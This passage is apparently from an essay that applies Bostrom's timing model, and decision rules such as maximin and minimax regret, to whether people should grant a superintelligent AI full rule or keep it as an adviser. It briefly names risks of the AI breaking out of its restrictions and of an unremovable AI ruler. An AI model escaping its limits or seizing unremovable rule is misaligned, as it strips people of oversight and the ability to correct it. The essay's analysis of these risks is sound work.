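At current death rates, about 62 million people would die during each year of delay, and a benevolent AI might have saved many of them. An adviser would prevent some of these deaths by providing some of its cures while people waited, so the more useful it was, the less reason people would have to hurry towards full rule. Bostrom finds a similar effect in his model. With an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause lengthens from about 6 to 18 years if some other advance has already lowered death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence.

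All this assumes that people who wait can still accept or refuse the offer later. Accepting an irreversible offer ends that choice at once, but waiting might end it too if the AI broke out of its restrictions or another country accepted first.

### Caution about risk

Few people value a gamble at its average outcome, as an expected-value calculation does. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. He models this reluctance by making each additional year of life worth a little less than the one before. The table applies his middle setting, and two other assumptions, to the choice between full rule and the adviser.

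| How people value extra years | Highest acceptable risk from full rule | The same, if a year under full rule counts for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 32% | 15% |
| Each extra year counts slightly less | 26% | 13% |
| The future counts for 3% less each year | 6% | Refuse at any risk |
| Years beyond 1,000 count for nothing | 5% | Refuse at any risk |

Mild risk aversion makes a modest difference. Discounting matters far more, because the advantage of full rule over the adviser consists of years in the distant future. The last row shows a similar result for people who think 1,000 years is enough. Bostrom discusses a stricter version of this view, that a life is complete at about 70, and argues that people who hold it mistake the miseries of present old age for a limit on how much life is worth having. He may be right, but nobody has lived for 1,000 years, so people can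 only guess how much they would want another 400.

### Rules for unknown probabilities

The calculations also require a probability that the AI is benevolent, and people might not have a reliable estimate. If they can say only that it lies between 50 and 90 per cent, accepting the AI now could be worth anything from −50 to +70, while waiting for a perfect test would be worth between +45 and +81. Waiting is better at every probability in that range, so people could agree to wait without settling on one.

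Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, accepting might lead to −200 while refusing leads to 0, so maximin favours refusing. Under minimax regret, they choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is how much worse they could do than if they had known the truth. Accepting a bad AI would leave them 200 worse off than refusing it, and refusing a good one would leave them 100 worse off than accepting it, so this rule also favours refusing. If they could wait for a perfect test, though, their maximum regret from waiting would be the 10 points lost to the delay.

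Maximin would give the same answer if the chance of a bad AI were one in a billion. That makes it a poor rule for everyday life, where anyone who followed it strictly would never cross a road to buy bread. John Rawls thought it suited choices where people have no reliable probabilities, the safe option is good enough, and the alternatives could be intolerable. The offer comes close to meeting all three conditions if the adviser would give people most of what they want. Maximin is harder to defend for someone dying of a disease that would be cured in time only under full rule, because the supposedly safe option is intolerable for that person.

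### Future generations

Caring about people not yet born usually strengthens the case for waiting. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. The delay lowers these people's life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent.

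Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. Suppose something other than AI, such as an engineered plague, has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of wiping out humanity, and a successful launch would remove this danger. Waiting then improves humanity's chances until the risk from the AI falls to about 1 per cent, which takes 29 years from the same starting point. At current death rates, about 1.8 billion people would die in that time. Anyone who cares about both present and future people has to decide how many of those deaths a safer launch would justify.

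The acceptable risk also depends on whether the AI lengthens lives. Jones finds that people who give more weight to the future should accept less risk if the AI only makes them rich. If it also halves death rates, they might accept a risk above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. That result assumes that lives would stay short for ever without the AI. It gives little support to full rule by an AI if an AI adviser could eventually provide the same medicine.

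Full rule by an AI puts future generations at risk even if nobody dies, because people born centuries later would live under a ruler they couldn't remove. Adelstein would answer that human rule also puts future generations at risk, especially if most future people are digital minds. Concern for future generations makes the decision more important but doesn't settle which kind of rule is better for them.

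### Rights and the list of options

People who treat freedom as a limit that no benefit can override would rule out giving the AI full power before calculating anything. The calculation would still help them choose between an AI that only advises and one with a narrow mandate and an end date, or decide how long to wait before granting either role.

Consent can work as a limit in the same way. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy left no room for the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that a risk analysis could inform the decision no matter who made it. But superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion patients, so giving each of them a right to refuse would in practice rule it out.

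Many people hold a middle view that a right normally outweighs any benefit but gives way if the stakes are high enough. For example, most people think it is wrong to break into a stranger's cabin, but not for a hiker who will otherwise freeze to death. A hiker with a warm tent would not have that excuse. Similarly, someone with this view would consider full rule only if refusing it would lead to a catastrophe that no smaller grant of power could prevent. Showing this requires evidence about the adviser and the narrow mandate as well as about full rule.
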